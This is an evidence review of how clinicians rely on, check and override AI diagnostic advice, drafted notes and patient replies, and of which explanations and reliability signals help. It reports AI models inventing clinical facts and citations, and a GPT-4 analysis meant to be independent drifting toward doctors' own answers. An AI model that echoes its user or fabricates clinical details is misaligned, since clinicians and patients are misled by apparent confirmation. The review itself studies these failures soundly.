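Clinicians might anchor less on an AI's answer if they commit to their own before seeing it. Everett and colleagues compared answering first with seeing the AI's answer first. In their trial, 70 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The doctors used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently and then set out where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed.

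Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources alone, 82% when they answered before the AI and then revised, and 85% when the AI answered first. The AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group did about 9% better, a statistically significant difference.

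The AI did very well on these cases and nobody planted errors, so deferring to it usually led to the right answer. The result doesn't show that AI-first is safer, because an order that encourages deference will do well in such a trial but badly when the AI is wrong. A fair test would try both orders with a realistic mixture of right and wrong advice, and report RAIR (the share of cases in which doctors accept the AI's corrections) and RSR (the share in which they keep their own right answers).

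When the doctors who answered first then saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. In 11 of those 12 cases, the score fell by one point out of four.

When doctors answered first, their answers also unexpectedly influenced the AI's. The doctors pasted their answers into the software along with the case, and the model's analysis, which was meant to be independent, drifted towards what they had written, despite instructions to disregard it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had. A doctor who takes that agreement as confirmation may be seeing their own answers repeated. To prevent this, the software could produce its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

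### Catching errors in notes and messages

Hospitals usually rely on the clinician who signs an AI-drafted note or message to catch its errors. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers of AI output. Clinicians reviewing a draft also see the AI's version before writing anything themselves.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studied 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe for two months in 2024. The physicians assessed 356 of their own draft notes. They found that 18% had omissions, 11.5% contained invented information, and 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. The most serious errors included an instruction to start aspirin that was not part of the plan and a false statement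 that the patient had diabetes.

In a partly separate set of 960 notes, physicians left 14.9% unedited. Some of those drafts may have needed no changes, and a physician who changes half the words in a note can still miss a wrong dose. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, probably more because of the physicians' habits than the quality of their drafts. The 5.3% may also be too low, because it would not include errors that physicians overlooked while assessing the notes.

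Two other studies come closer to showing which errors clinicians miss when they review AI drafts. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from it deleted the claim, and the least experienced one left it in. Six other drafts left something out, but physicians writing without the drafts omitted the same items more than half the time. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, reviewers judged that AI drafts edited by physicians contained more invented information than summaries physicians wrote themselves. Most of the inventions were not severe. The editors had only three minutes for each summary, though physicians on a busy ward may not have much longer.

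Clinicians catch many errors in AI-drafted notes. In interviews for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, they described correcting the names of uncommon drugs and a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. They couldn't report the errors they had missed. In a survey of UK general practitioners, *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% of users said they correct nearly all their AI-drafted notes, while 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer. The second group may have simpler patients or a better tool, or may be checking less.

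AI-drafted replies to patients carry similar risks. In a 2024 study, radiation oncologists judged 58.3% of GPT-4's replies fit to send without editing. But 7.1% could have put the patient at risk if sent unedited, and 0.6% posed a risk of death, according to Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*. The unsafe drafts usually left out an urgent instruction, which is easy to overlook when a reply is fluent and friendly.

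These figures describe drafts before review, and in practice clinicians seem fairly wary of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of them and almost always needed to edit them before sending. After researchers analysed 146,000 portal conversations, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) pointed out that errors can take up doctors' time. A draft only saves time if checking it is quicker than writing the reply, so a clinician under pressure has a reason to check less.

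### Rejecting advice that is right

Rejecting correct AI advice also harms patients, but the harm is harder to notice because the clinician makes the same mistake they would have made without the AI. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on algorithm aversion find that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate than they are. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. The magazine also reports that where AI alone outperformed people, adding a person to check its work made the results significantly worse.

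Anchoring can also lead clinicians to reject right advice, if they anchor on their own first answer. They know their own reasons in detail, while the AI's answer may come with none they can assess. A clinician who has seen many false alarms may dismiss a true one. In Kenya, some clinicians did not follow correct red alerts from a traffic-light system. Legal responsibility can encourage clinicians either to accept or to reject advice. Sánchez notes that they might be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for disregarding a right one.

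The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which people usually cite for over-reliance, also contains signs of under-reliance. Even with the correct category in front of them, radiologists at every level of experience chose a different one nearly a fifth of the time. Had they accepted every suggestion, they would have been right in all of those cases. (Some of this may be legitimate disagreement, since the categories call for judgement.)

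In a better-known trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians had to write their own prompts, and some may never have seen answers as good as the ones that scored 92%, so their lower scores don't necessarily mean that they rejected good advice.

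The later trial by Everett and colleagues used the same cases and a similar model. Doctors pasted in the whole case, received a structured analysis, and scored 82% to 85%. This suggests that a good part of the earlier gap came from how physicians obtained the advice, including bad prompts, which training them to trust AI more would not have fixed. However, the later group also had more experience with such tools.

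### Seniority and skill

The evidence on seniority is conflicting. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study still chose the right category 45.5% of the time, more than twice as often as the least experienced. They also did slightly better when the suggestion was right, so they weren't simply ignoring advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast-imaging decisions, more training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90%, though only 20 residents took part.

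Everett and colleagues, however, found no significant effect of years of experience on scores. The physicians in the Vinas experiments had worked for more than ten years on average, and they showed the same pattern as the general public.

I think the best explanation is that seniority helps when it gives people a way to check the particular answer. A radiologist who has read tens of thousands of mammograms can see that a suggested category doesn't fit the image. Nobody has experience of an invented disease, so the physicians in the Vinas experiments could only compare recovery rates, a skill that ordinary practice may not teach well. If this is right, a senior cardiologist using AI to diagnose a skin condition may be about as vulnerable to wrong advice as a junior doctor.

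Relying on AI may also weaken the skill that protects senior staff. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies without AI, they found growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their centres introduced AI detection, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The fall might reflect different patients or the time of year, and one six-month study can't show that any loss of skill lasts.

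### Whether planted errors exaggerate the risk

A fair objection to these experiments is that the AI was wrong far too often. It was wrong in half of the cases for one group in the Qazi trial and in 30% of the main set of mammograms. Current models are also much better than GPT-4o. The harm from accepted errors is roughly the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that clinicians accept. Clinicians who accept 60% of wrong advice would accept it in 30 of every 100 cases if the AI is wrong half the time, and in about one if it is wrong 2% of the time.

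A high error rate can also lead experiments to underestimate the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians would accept in practice. People who keep running into mistakes tend to become suspicious, while someone who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row may hardly look at the next one. Planted-error trials can therefore show that doctors miss errors they could have caught, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how many patients its software will harm.

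Some evidence comes from AI errors that researchers did not plant. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, language models worked from real admission records. When their output was misleading, physicians' second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing physicians the model's reasoning didn't help. The size of this effect is extremely uncertain, and an unchanged answer doesn't necessarily mean the output did harm. The Everett trial offers clearer evidence. Scores fell in 12 cases after unaltered AI advice, though they rose in 52.

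Large trials in real clinics directly measure whether the benefits of AI advice outweigh the harms. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, reviewed by Sánchez, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard double reading. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000), so the trial showed no sign that missed prompts had cancelled out the gain. This is much better evidence about breast screening than any experiment with planted errors. It may not apply to diagnosis with a language model, because a radiologist can check a flagged spot by looking at it, while checking a proposed diagnosis can take nearly as much reasoning as making one.

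## Whether explanations, sources and reliability signals calibrate trust

Clinicians can check an AI's advice more quickly if the software shows them something to check it against. Designers mostly use four kinds of information: why the AI gave the advice, what sources support it, how confident the AI is, and how well it has done on similar cases. A tool that recommends 6 units of insulin an hour might show that blood sugar has been rising for three hours, quote the hospital's insulin protocol, display a confidence score of 90%, or show that specialists agreed with 70% of its past doses for patients on steroids.

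Explanations, sources and reliability signals could help clinicians tell right advice from wrong, or they could just make all advice more persuasive. Researchers need separate results for right and wrong advice to find out which. A useful signal raises RAIR (corrections accepted) or RSR (right answers kept) without a matching loss in the other. Many studies can't show this. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, used only correct advice, so anything that made participants more likely to follow the advice would have improved their accuracy.

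### Reasons for the advice

In medical imaging, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of a scan that most influenced the AI's answer. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) object in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* that such maps don't let physicians verify the answer. A red patch over the left lung shows a radiologist where to look, but they still have to decide whether the shadow there is a tumour.

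A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a test of whether heat maps add anything to an AI's prediction. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The additional gain from the heat map was not statistically significant.

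Explanations raise clinicians' confidence more consistently than their accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reported gains in both trust and confidence, and *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reported a gain in accuracy. But in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), 16 kidney and pregnancy clinicians became more confident and found the work less demanding with an explanatory display, while their accuracy stayed about the same. The lower workload is a benefit, but the extra confidence may not be, because a clinician who feels surer without being more accurate may be less likely to ask a colleague.

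Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes an experiment that measured physicians' accuracy separately for correct and incorrect AI advice. Some physicians saw local explanations, which highlight parts of the image, and others saw global ones, which show similar images from past cases. When the AI was right, average accuracy was 92.8% with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, average accuracy was 23.6% with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones.

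Local explanations raised accuracy by 7.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when it was wrong, so they would raise average accuracy unless the AI was wrong at least three-quarters of the time. But they did so by getting physicians to agree with the AI sooner, whether or not its advice was correct. When the AI was wrong, about three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either kind of explanation.

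Earlier studies had similar results. Jabbour and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2023 that explanations did not protect clinicians from a systematically biased model. In an eye-tracking experiment in a simulated intensive care unit, doctors looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not pay noticeably more attention to the explanations beside them. They seem to have recognised from their own knowledge that something was wrong, but not used the explanations to work out what it was.

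Written explanations from a language model may be more persuasive than heat maps. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the AI's answer came with a confidence score alone, similar images, a heat map or a written explanation. Written explanations made laypeople more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The result for physicians is less settled. The 2025 version described them as resilient, but TechFeed, summarising the version Nature Medicine published in August 2026, reports that the written explanations harmed them.

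A direct way to test an explanation is to replace it with a false one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes this test in ten cases. Without telling the clinicians, the researchers shuffled the factors listed as reasons for each insulin dose, so a dose might be attributed to the wrong factor. If clinicians follow a dose just as readily with a shuffled explanation, they are not using the explanation's content. Ten cases are too few to settle much, but a hospital could easily run the same test with more cases before buying a product.

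Explanations might better help clinicians tell correct advice from incorrect advice if they showed work that a clinician can check. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-o3, a model that can search the literature, use calculators and examine images, and that shows these steps to the user. In one case, a 24-year-old woman had a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. Without its tools, the model recommended adenosine, the standard first drug. With them, it also began with adenosine, but checked that choice against her history, found a guideline warning that the drug can cause dangerous airway spasm in people with asthma, and changed to verapamil, the correct answer.

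Three physicians assessed 315 cases and judged the model's reasoning with tools trustworthy in 265 of them (84%). The model's final answer was correct in only about 110 cases, so the physicians trusted reasoning that led to a wrong answer in at least about 155.

The physicians were more discerning about final answers. They ranked the tool-using model's answer above those of two other models in about 95% of the cases where it was right, and in 23.9% of the cases where it was wrong. Yan and colleagues call the 23.9% over-reliance, but the physicians had to rank one of the three answers first even if all three were wrong, so the figure doesn't show that they would have acted on a wrong answer. It is also unclear how much the visible steps helped, because the model was right more often with its tools than without them (about 35% versus 22% of the time), and physicians might have preferred its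 answers for that reason alone.

### Sources that support the advice

Claim-by-claim fact-checking splits a recommendation for a cancer patient into individual statements, such as those about drugs, doses and stages of disease, and links each one to a passage in a treatment guideline. Peeken and colleagues (2025) proposed the method because language models invent facts, and giving them source documents only partly solves the problem.

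In a randomised trial in 2026, Adams, Marx and colleagues tested how fact-checking and more traditional ways of making AI transparent affect clinicians' trust. The 356 clinicians gave 7,476 ratings. Fact-checking raised the share expressing trust from 26.9% to 66.5%, a difference of 0.94 standard deviations. The traditional methods raised trust by 0.25 to 0.50 standard deviations.

That is a very large effect on trust, but the trial has not shown that clinicians became better at rejecting wrong advice. It reports trust ratings but no results for decisions, and it does not give separate figures for right and wrong recommendations. If 90% of the recommendations were right, an overall figure of 66.5% could mean that clinicians trusted 70% of the right ones and 35% of the wrong ones, which would be excellent, or that they trusted 66% of the right ones and 71% of the wrong ones.

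Fact-checking should be good at catching an invented dose or a guideline that doesn't exist. It is probably weaker when every statement is true but the recommendation is still wrong for the patient. In the asthma case, a guideline does name adenosine as the standard first drug for that heart rhythm. A fact-check would confirm that claim but miss the problem, because the recommendation never mentioned the patient's asthma.

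Being able to look up a source has some value in itself, since AI citations are often unreliable. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 28% of ChatGPT's citations were non-existent or outdated. Thirty urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that shows the relevant passage beside each answer. They rated UroBot's recommendations correct more often (73% against 50%) and its sources easier to verify (84% against 35%). Because these are ratings and UroBot gave better answers, the study can't show how a convincing source affects clinicians' trust in a wrong answer.

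In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built and tested CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and lists the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own. Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

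The average hides a sharp split according to how the physicians judged the citations.

| Physician's judgement of the passages | Accepted CORA's correction (RAIR) | Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were much more willing to give up their own answer when a citation looked supportive, which was good when CORA was right and bad when it was wrong. A passage can look supportive because it covers the right disease and drug, even if it lacks the fact that would settle the question.

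The physicians' judgements were mildly useful for predicting whether CORA was right. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. Those percentages imply that about 85% of CORA's right answers looked supported, compared with 46% of its wrong ones (11 of 24). Seeing support therefore raised the odds that CORA was right from 7 to 1 to about 13 to 1.

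The physicians were also too sceptical when they saw no support. In those cases, whenever exactly one of the two was right, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25 times. By mostly keeping their own answers, they saved 23 right answers and missed 33 corrections. Had they accepted everything CORA offered, they would have scored about 87.5%. (That says little about whether they should do so with patients, because these were exam questions and some errors are much worse than others.)

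The study didn't randomise perceived support and had no group that saw answers without citations, so the table doesn't prove that citations changed anyone's mind. A physician who already found CORA's answer plausible might have read the passages generously and also been more likely to switch. The most worrying figure, 8 of 23, is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 53%.

A causal effect is still quite likely. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations raised laypeople's stated trust even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. The effect in a clinic could also be larger than in the CORA study, where physicians didn't see which guideline or textbook a passage came from. A proper test would pair right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, only match its topic, or contradict it, and would include some answers with no passage.

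### Confidence and performance on similar cases

The other two kinds of information concern how likely the advice is to be right. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) recommends that clinical tools show how the AI performed on past cases like the current one. In its experiment with 272 people, showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases improved decisions, but showing its overall accuracy did not.

The participants in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) were US adults recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, not clinicians. They were paid to guess whether people earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and type of job. Most groups also saw an AI's guess. Participants made 40 decisions and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI was right on 32 of the 40, so always following it would have given a score of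 80%.

People without the AI averaged 78.0%. Those who saw only its guess averaged 79.0%, and those who also knew that it was 80% accurate averaged 79.6%. The average was 81.5% for people shown the AI's accuracy on similar people and 82.5% for those shown a confidence score. Only these last two groups did significantly better than the no-AI group, which the researchers recruited separately rather than by random assignment. The experiment therefore supports showing some information about the particular case, but gives no reason to prefer accuracy on similar people to a confidence score.

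The experiment is more informative about wrong advice. The AI was wrong on eight questions. The researchers chose four where the confidence score and the similar-cases figure were suitably low, and four where both were misleadingly high. The table shows the odds that people followed the AI relative to the odds for people who saw only its guess, so 2 means the odds were twice as high.

| Information shown | AI right | AI wrong, signal low | AI wrong, signal high |
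|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 1.3 | 1.4* | 1.3* |
| Confidence score | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar people | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

*Not statistically significant. This group saw no signal for the particular case, so its two columns refer only to the same questions.

The overall accuracy figure raised the odds of following the AI by about a third in every column, so it seems to have made people more compliant without making them more selective. Both case-specific signals helped people reject wrong advice when the signal was low, but made them much more likely to accept wrong advice when the signal was high. Across all eight wrong answers, neither signal significantly changed how often people followed the AI. The signals helped because they led people to accept more of the AI's right answers.

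Behzad and colleagues found that the similar-cases figure nearly doubled the odds of accepting a wrong answer when the AI was confident. *Beyond Confidence Scores* describes the figure as especially valuable in those cases, but these results don't support that. The figure may have done less harm than the confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Similar cases could still be the better signal in principle. A confidence score usually comes from the same calculation as the advice, whereas a record of past cases shows how often the AI was right. But it is hard to decide which cases count as similar. Behzad and colleagues trained a second model on the first one's mistakes and used it to sort people into groups, but the second model was only 66% accurate at predicting whether the first was wrong.

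A hospital would also have too few similar patients to estimate a tool's reliability precisely. For example, an insulin tool might have got 33 of 40 doses right (82.5%) for septic patients on steroids, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 91%. Including a broader group would make the estimate more precise, but that group would be less like the patient being treated.

Even a clear warning may have little effect if clinicians see it after they have followed an AI's advice. Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, asked 32 physicians to choose between two treatments for invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The physicians first saw trial results that favoured one treatment, then an AI's prediction for the individual patient, and finally a note on the AI's training data. In one scenario the AI contradicted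 the trial, and 23 physicians switched treatment. When they then learned that the AI had not been trained on any similar patients, their confidence fell, but only three changed their choice.

This is not clearly over-reliance, because the patient wouldn't have qualified for the trial either, so neither source fitted well. In another scenario, nine of the 32 changed their choice after the same warning. Hussain and colleagues also found that physicians mostly could not describe what they had just read about the model's validation. The warning might have had more effect if it had come with the prediction, before anyone had acted on it.

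Software can go further by hiding advice that is probably unreliable and telling the clinician that it has done so. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) questions the usual assumption that clinicians then decide as if the AI did not exist. A doctor who uses a tool every day may infer something from the missing advice. If the tool normally flags pneumonia, the doctor could take the lack of an answer as a hint that the patient doesn't have it.

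### A traffic light from three models

The most encouraging result from physicians comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of a reliability signal. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case.

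The light depended on three language models, which each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The trial's registered protocol lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three was the model whose advice they were rating. The light was red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three were 100% confident. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, for example, ratings of 100, 95 and 60 would average 85 and turn the light red.

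Physicians who saw the signal scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, the difference on those cases was about 15 points. The published summary gives only the overall difference, so it doesn't show whether the signal also made physicians doubt some good advice. The same group saw both the accuracy statement and the traffic light, so the trial can't separate their effects. An overall accuracy figure had little effect in the income experiment, which suggests that the traffic light accounted for most of the gain here, though results from laypeople guessing incomes are weak evidence about physicians.

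The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the light to flag. A person had inserted them into the advice, and GPT-5.1 would probably detect a serious mistake that it wouldn't have made itself. It is more likely to rate its own mistakes highly. Claude and Gemini might detect those, but models trained on much of the same text probably share some errors. The next trial should use mistakes that the AI actually made and report the light's colour for each one.

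### When the signal is wrong too

Case-specific confidence, performance on similar cases and whether a citation appears to support the advice all help to some extent to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice, but a single figure for overall accuracy doesn't. Most explanations seem to do little beyond making the AI more convincing. The benefit of the signals that do help depends mainly on how often they flag incorrect advice, rather than on how often they are right overall.

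The CORA study gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Physicians kept 92% of their right answers when CORA's wrong answer looked unsupported, and 34.8% when it looked supported. If those differences are causal, and *u* is the share of wrong answers that look unsupported, then:

RSR = 92% × *u* + 34.8% × (1 − *u*)

In the study, 25 of the 48 wrong answers looked unsupported (*u* = 52%), which gives the overall RSR of about 65%. RSR would rise to about 81% if four out of five wrong answers looked unsupported, and fall to 46% if only one in five did. At 46%, physicians who would have kept 65% of their right answers without citations would be safer without them, at least when CORA is wrong.

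A signal can be right most of the time and still have a low *u*. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a light that is always green would be right 98% of the time but catch none of the errors. A hospital choosing a product should therefore ask what share of the AI's errors the signal flagged, and how much correct advice it also flagged.

Explanations, sources and reliability signals often fail to reveal an AI's error because whatever caused the error also affects them. An AI that mistakes one rash for another will look up the wrong disease and find genuine passages about it. Similarly, if an insulin pump's glucose sensor reads too high, the pump can recommend too much insulin and explain, based on its data, that blood sugar is rising. The protocol supports that dose for that reading, the confidence score is high, and the pump has done well for past patients with similar readings. All of this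 information is reassuring, but it all depends on the faulty sensor. Testing a drop of the patient's blood with a bedside meter can reveal the error because the meter doesn't rely on that sensor.

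## Professional autonomy and the power to override

Spotting an error helps the patient only if the clinician can act on it. A nurse whose bedside test shows that the pump's glucose sensor reads too high needs the authority to stop the pump. That authority is part of professional autonomy, which staff in the Derby interviews wanted to keep. Professional autonomy is authority over a patient's care that the law, the licensing body and the employer recognise, and it covers only decisions the clinician is trained to make.

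Professional autonomy is different from personal preference. If an anaesthetist dislikes a pump's menus, a hospital can reasonably overrule that preference to save money. But an anaesthetist who disconnects the pump because this patient's blood pressure is collapsing has a clinical reason, which a colleague could examine and dispute.

Control is also different from final sign-off. A doctor who has 40 AI-drafted notes to sign at the end of a shift gives final approval to all of them but may have little real control over any. An intensive-care nurse has considerable control over an infusion if she sets the pump's target, watches the trend and can stop it, even though she doesn't sign for any of the doses.

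Engineers use "autonomy" to mean a machine's ability to act without human confirmation. Sujan and colleagues call the most advanced pump in their scenario autonomous, and they report that intensive-care staff see themselves as autonomous practitioners. The two kinds of autonomy can coexist, because a nurse loses authority over a pump that sets its own rate mainly when the nurse can no longer limit or interrupt it.

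### Responsibility and control

The argument for protecting professional autonomy has four premises:

1. Clinicians answer for what happens to their patients.
2. People should answer for an outcome only if they have some control over it.
3. Nobody controls a treatment that they can't refuse.
4. Refusing takes knowledge, time and safety from reprisal.

If all of these are true, a hospital that holds clinicians responsible for AI-assisted care owes them more than a button marked "override".

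Clinicians are currently responsible for their patients only because courts, regulators and employers have made them so. Those bodies could instead make the manufacturer responsible for a pump's doses. In the Derby interviews about the imagined pump, one concern was that responsibility for incidents might fall on clinicians by default. The argument therefore shows only that responsibility and control should go together. A hospital can achieve that by giving clinicians more control or less responsibility.

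Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Human-AI Teaming in the ICU*. They surveyed 19 data scientists and interviewed 61 intensive-care doctors and nurses. They argue that users who carry the responsibility need control. Full control may be impossible because nobody can interpret the output or because staff have lost the necessary skills, and they argue that legal responsibility should then move elsewhere, for instance to the AI's supplier. This seems right for much of what an automatic pump does. A pump that recalculates its rate every ten minutes makes 72 decisions in a 12-hour shift, and a nurse can't fairly be held responsible for each of them, but can be for ignoring an obvious fault.

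People need some control over work to be responsible for it, but they don't need complete control. A senior doctor answers for the work of junior doctors who treat patients overnight, which seems fair because the senior doctor supervises them, sets rules about when to call and can step in. Clinicians who supervise an AI need comparable influence, but they don't need to approve every step.

Clinicians must be able to refuse an AI's decision to have control, but that is not enough. A nurse who stops an insulin pump must also be able to set the rate by hand, or the patient gets no insulin.

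### What clinicians say they want to control

The clinicians in Bienefeld and colleagues' study welcomed a high degree of automation for monitoring and documentation, provided that the AI was reliable enough not to need constant watching. For analysing data, diagnosing and prescribing, they wanted help but insisted on making the final decision. They gave patient safety as their reason, not professional status. Interviews can't establish whether this was their only reason, since few people would tell a researcher that they were protecting their status. Their willingness to hand over documentation is also weak evidence that status didn't matter, because most doctors would happily give up paperwork anyway.

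Some data scientists were more protective of doctors' role than the clinicians were. Nearly half of the data scientists (47%) thought AI shouldn't be used for diagnostic decisions, partly because diagnosis is so central to being a doctor, whereas all the clinicians wanted AI to support them in diagnosis.

Findings from general practice look similar. Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, interviewed 13 general practitioners (two in training), three nurses, two pharmacists and two geriatricians in the English West Midlands. Most considered how an AI tool might help them choose an antidepressant for a fictional patient with several long-term illnesses. Sixteen of the 20 said that an experienced clinician and an informed patient must oversee any decision the tool advised, and one GP feared that clinicians would become "the servants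 of an AI".

It is less clear how much the clinicians would check the AI's suggestions. Eleven of the 20 would be comfortable trusting a suggestion that matched their usual practice, and one GP said that double-checking would defeat the purpose of the tool. If clinicians look closely only at unfamiliar suggestions, they will miss errors that resemble ordinary practice and may reject good advice because it is new to them. Eighteen of the 20 had little or no experience of AI in healthcare, so these are mostly predictions about their own behaviour.

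*Qualitative study on physicians’ acceptance of a clinical decision support system* (Yang, Cheng and Kuo, 2025) proposes adding autonomy to UTAUT, a standard model of technology acceptance. UTAUT predicts whether people will use a tool based on four factors: whether they expect it to help, how easy it is to use, whether people around them support it, and whether they have the necessary resources. The researchers interviewed 17 kidney doctors in Taiwan whose hospital had used software since 2019 to recommend doses of anaemia drugs. Nearly all the doctors were positive about all four factors, and all 17 intended to keep using the software. Yet they estimated that they followed only 50% to 90% of its recommendations. Yang and colleagues think a need for autonomy helps explain the gap.

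The proposal is plausible, but this study gives it only weak support. UTAUT predicts whether people use a tool, and a doctor who reads every recommendation and rejects three in ten is still using it fully. Sixteen of the 17 doctors pointed to limits in the software, such as the few facts it considers, and these limits could explain the rejections even if autonomy played no part. The doctors also said that the software did not threaten their autonomy, and one said this was because nothing about it was mandatory.

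Twelve of the 17 doctors interviewed said that the software must never issue prescriptions itself, however strong the evidence for it, and one called mandatory acceptance of its advice "coercion". The software follows fixed rules, and the lead researcher was a senior colleague of everyone interviewed. An experiment could test the proposal by randomly assigning doctors to an optional version of the software or one that made its advice difficult to reject, then measuring their sense of control and their prescriptions.

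### A nurse and a sepsis flag

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a nurse who refused to act on an AI alert. Adam Hart was helping in the emergency department of a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, and the charge nurse, who was running the shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing and the fluid might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

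Hart and the AI may both have been right, because the patient could well have had sepsis and the flag may have been correct. If Hart was right, the mistake was in the protocol, which turned a prediction about infection into an order for fluids without any check on the kidneys, and a more accurate sepsis model would not have prevented it.

Nobody can be sure how the fluids would have affected the patient. The account comes from Hart, and the hospital would not comment on the case, though it said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it. If she had died of untreated sepsis, the same refusal might have looked like negligence, so it is fairer to judge Hart on what was known at the time. Hart had examined the patient and, before refusing, gave a specific reason that the alert did not address.

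The outcome also depended on the doctor happening to be nearby. Hart could decline to give the fluids but couldn't prescribe dopamine, so without the doctor the patient might have had neither for some time. A hospital could reduce this reliance on luck with a rule that a nurse who objects to a treatment prompted by an AI alert calls a named doctor, who must decide within a few minutes.

### What refusal can cost

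Hart knew enough to object and found the time, but risked a reprimand. Many nurses seem to expect similar trouble. Black Book Research, a consultancy, polled 202 nurses in August 2026, and only 38% said they felt safe overriding AI, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. Even if the sample were random, the true figure could be between about 31% and 45%. Some of the other 62% may have had no opinion rather than feeling unsafe.

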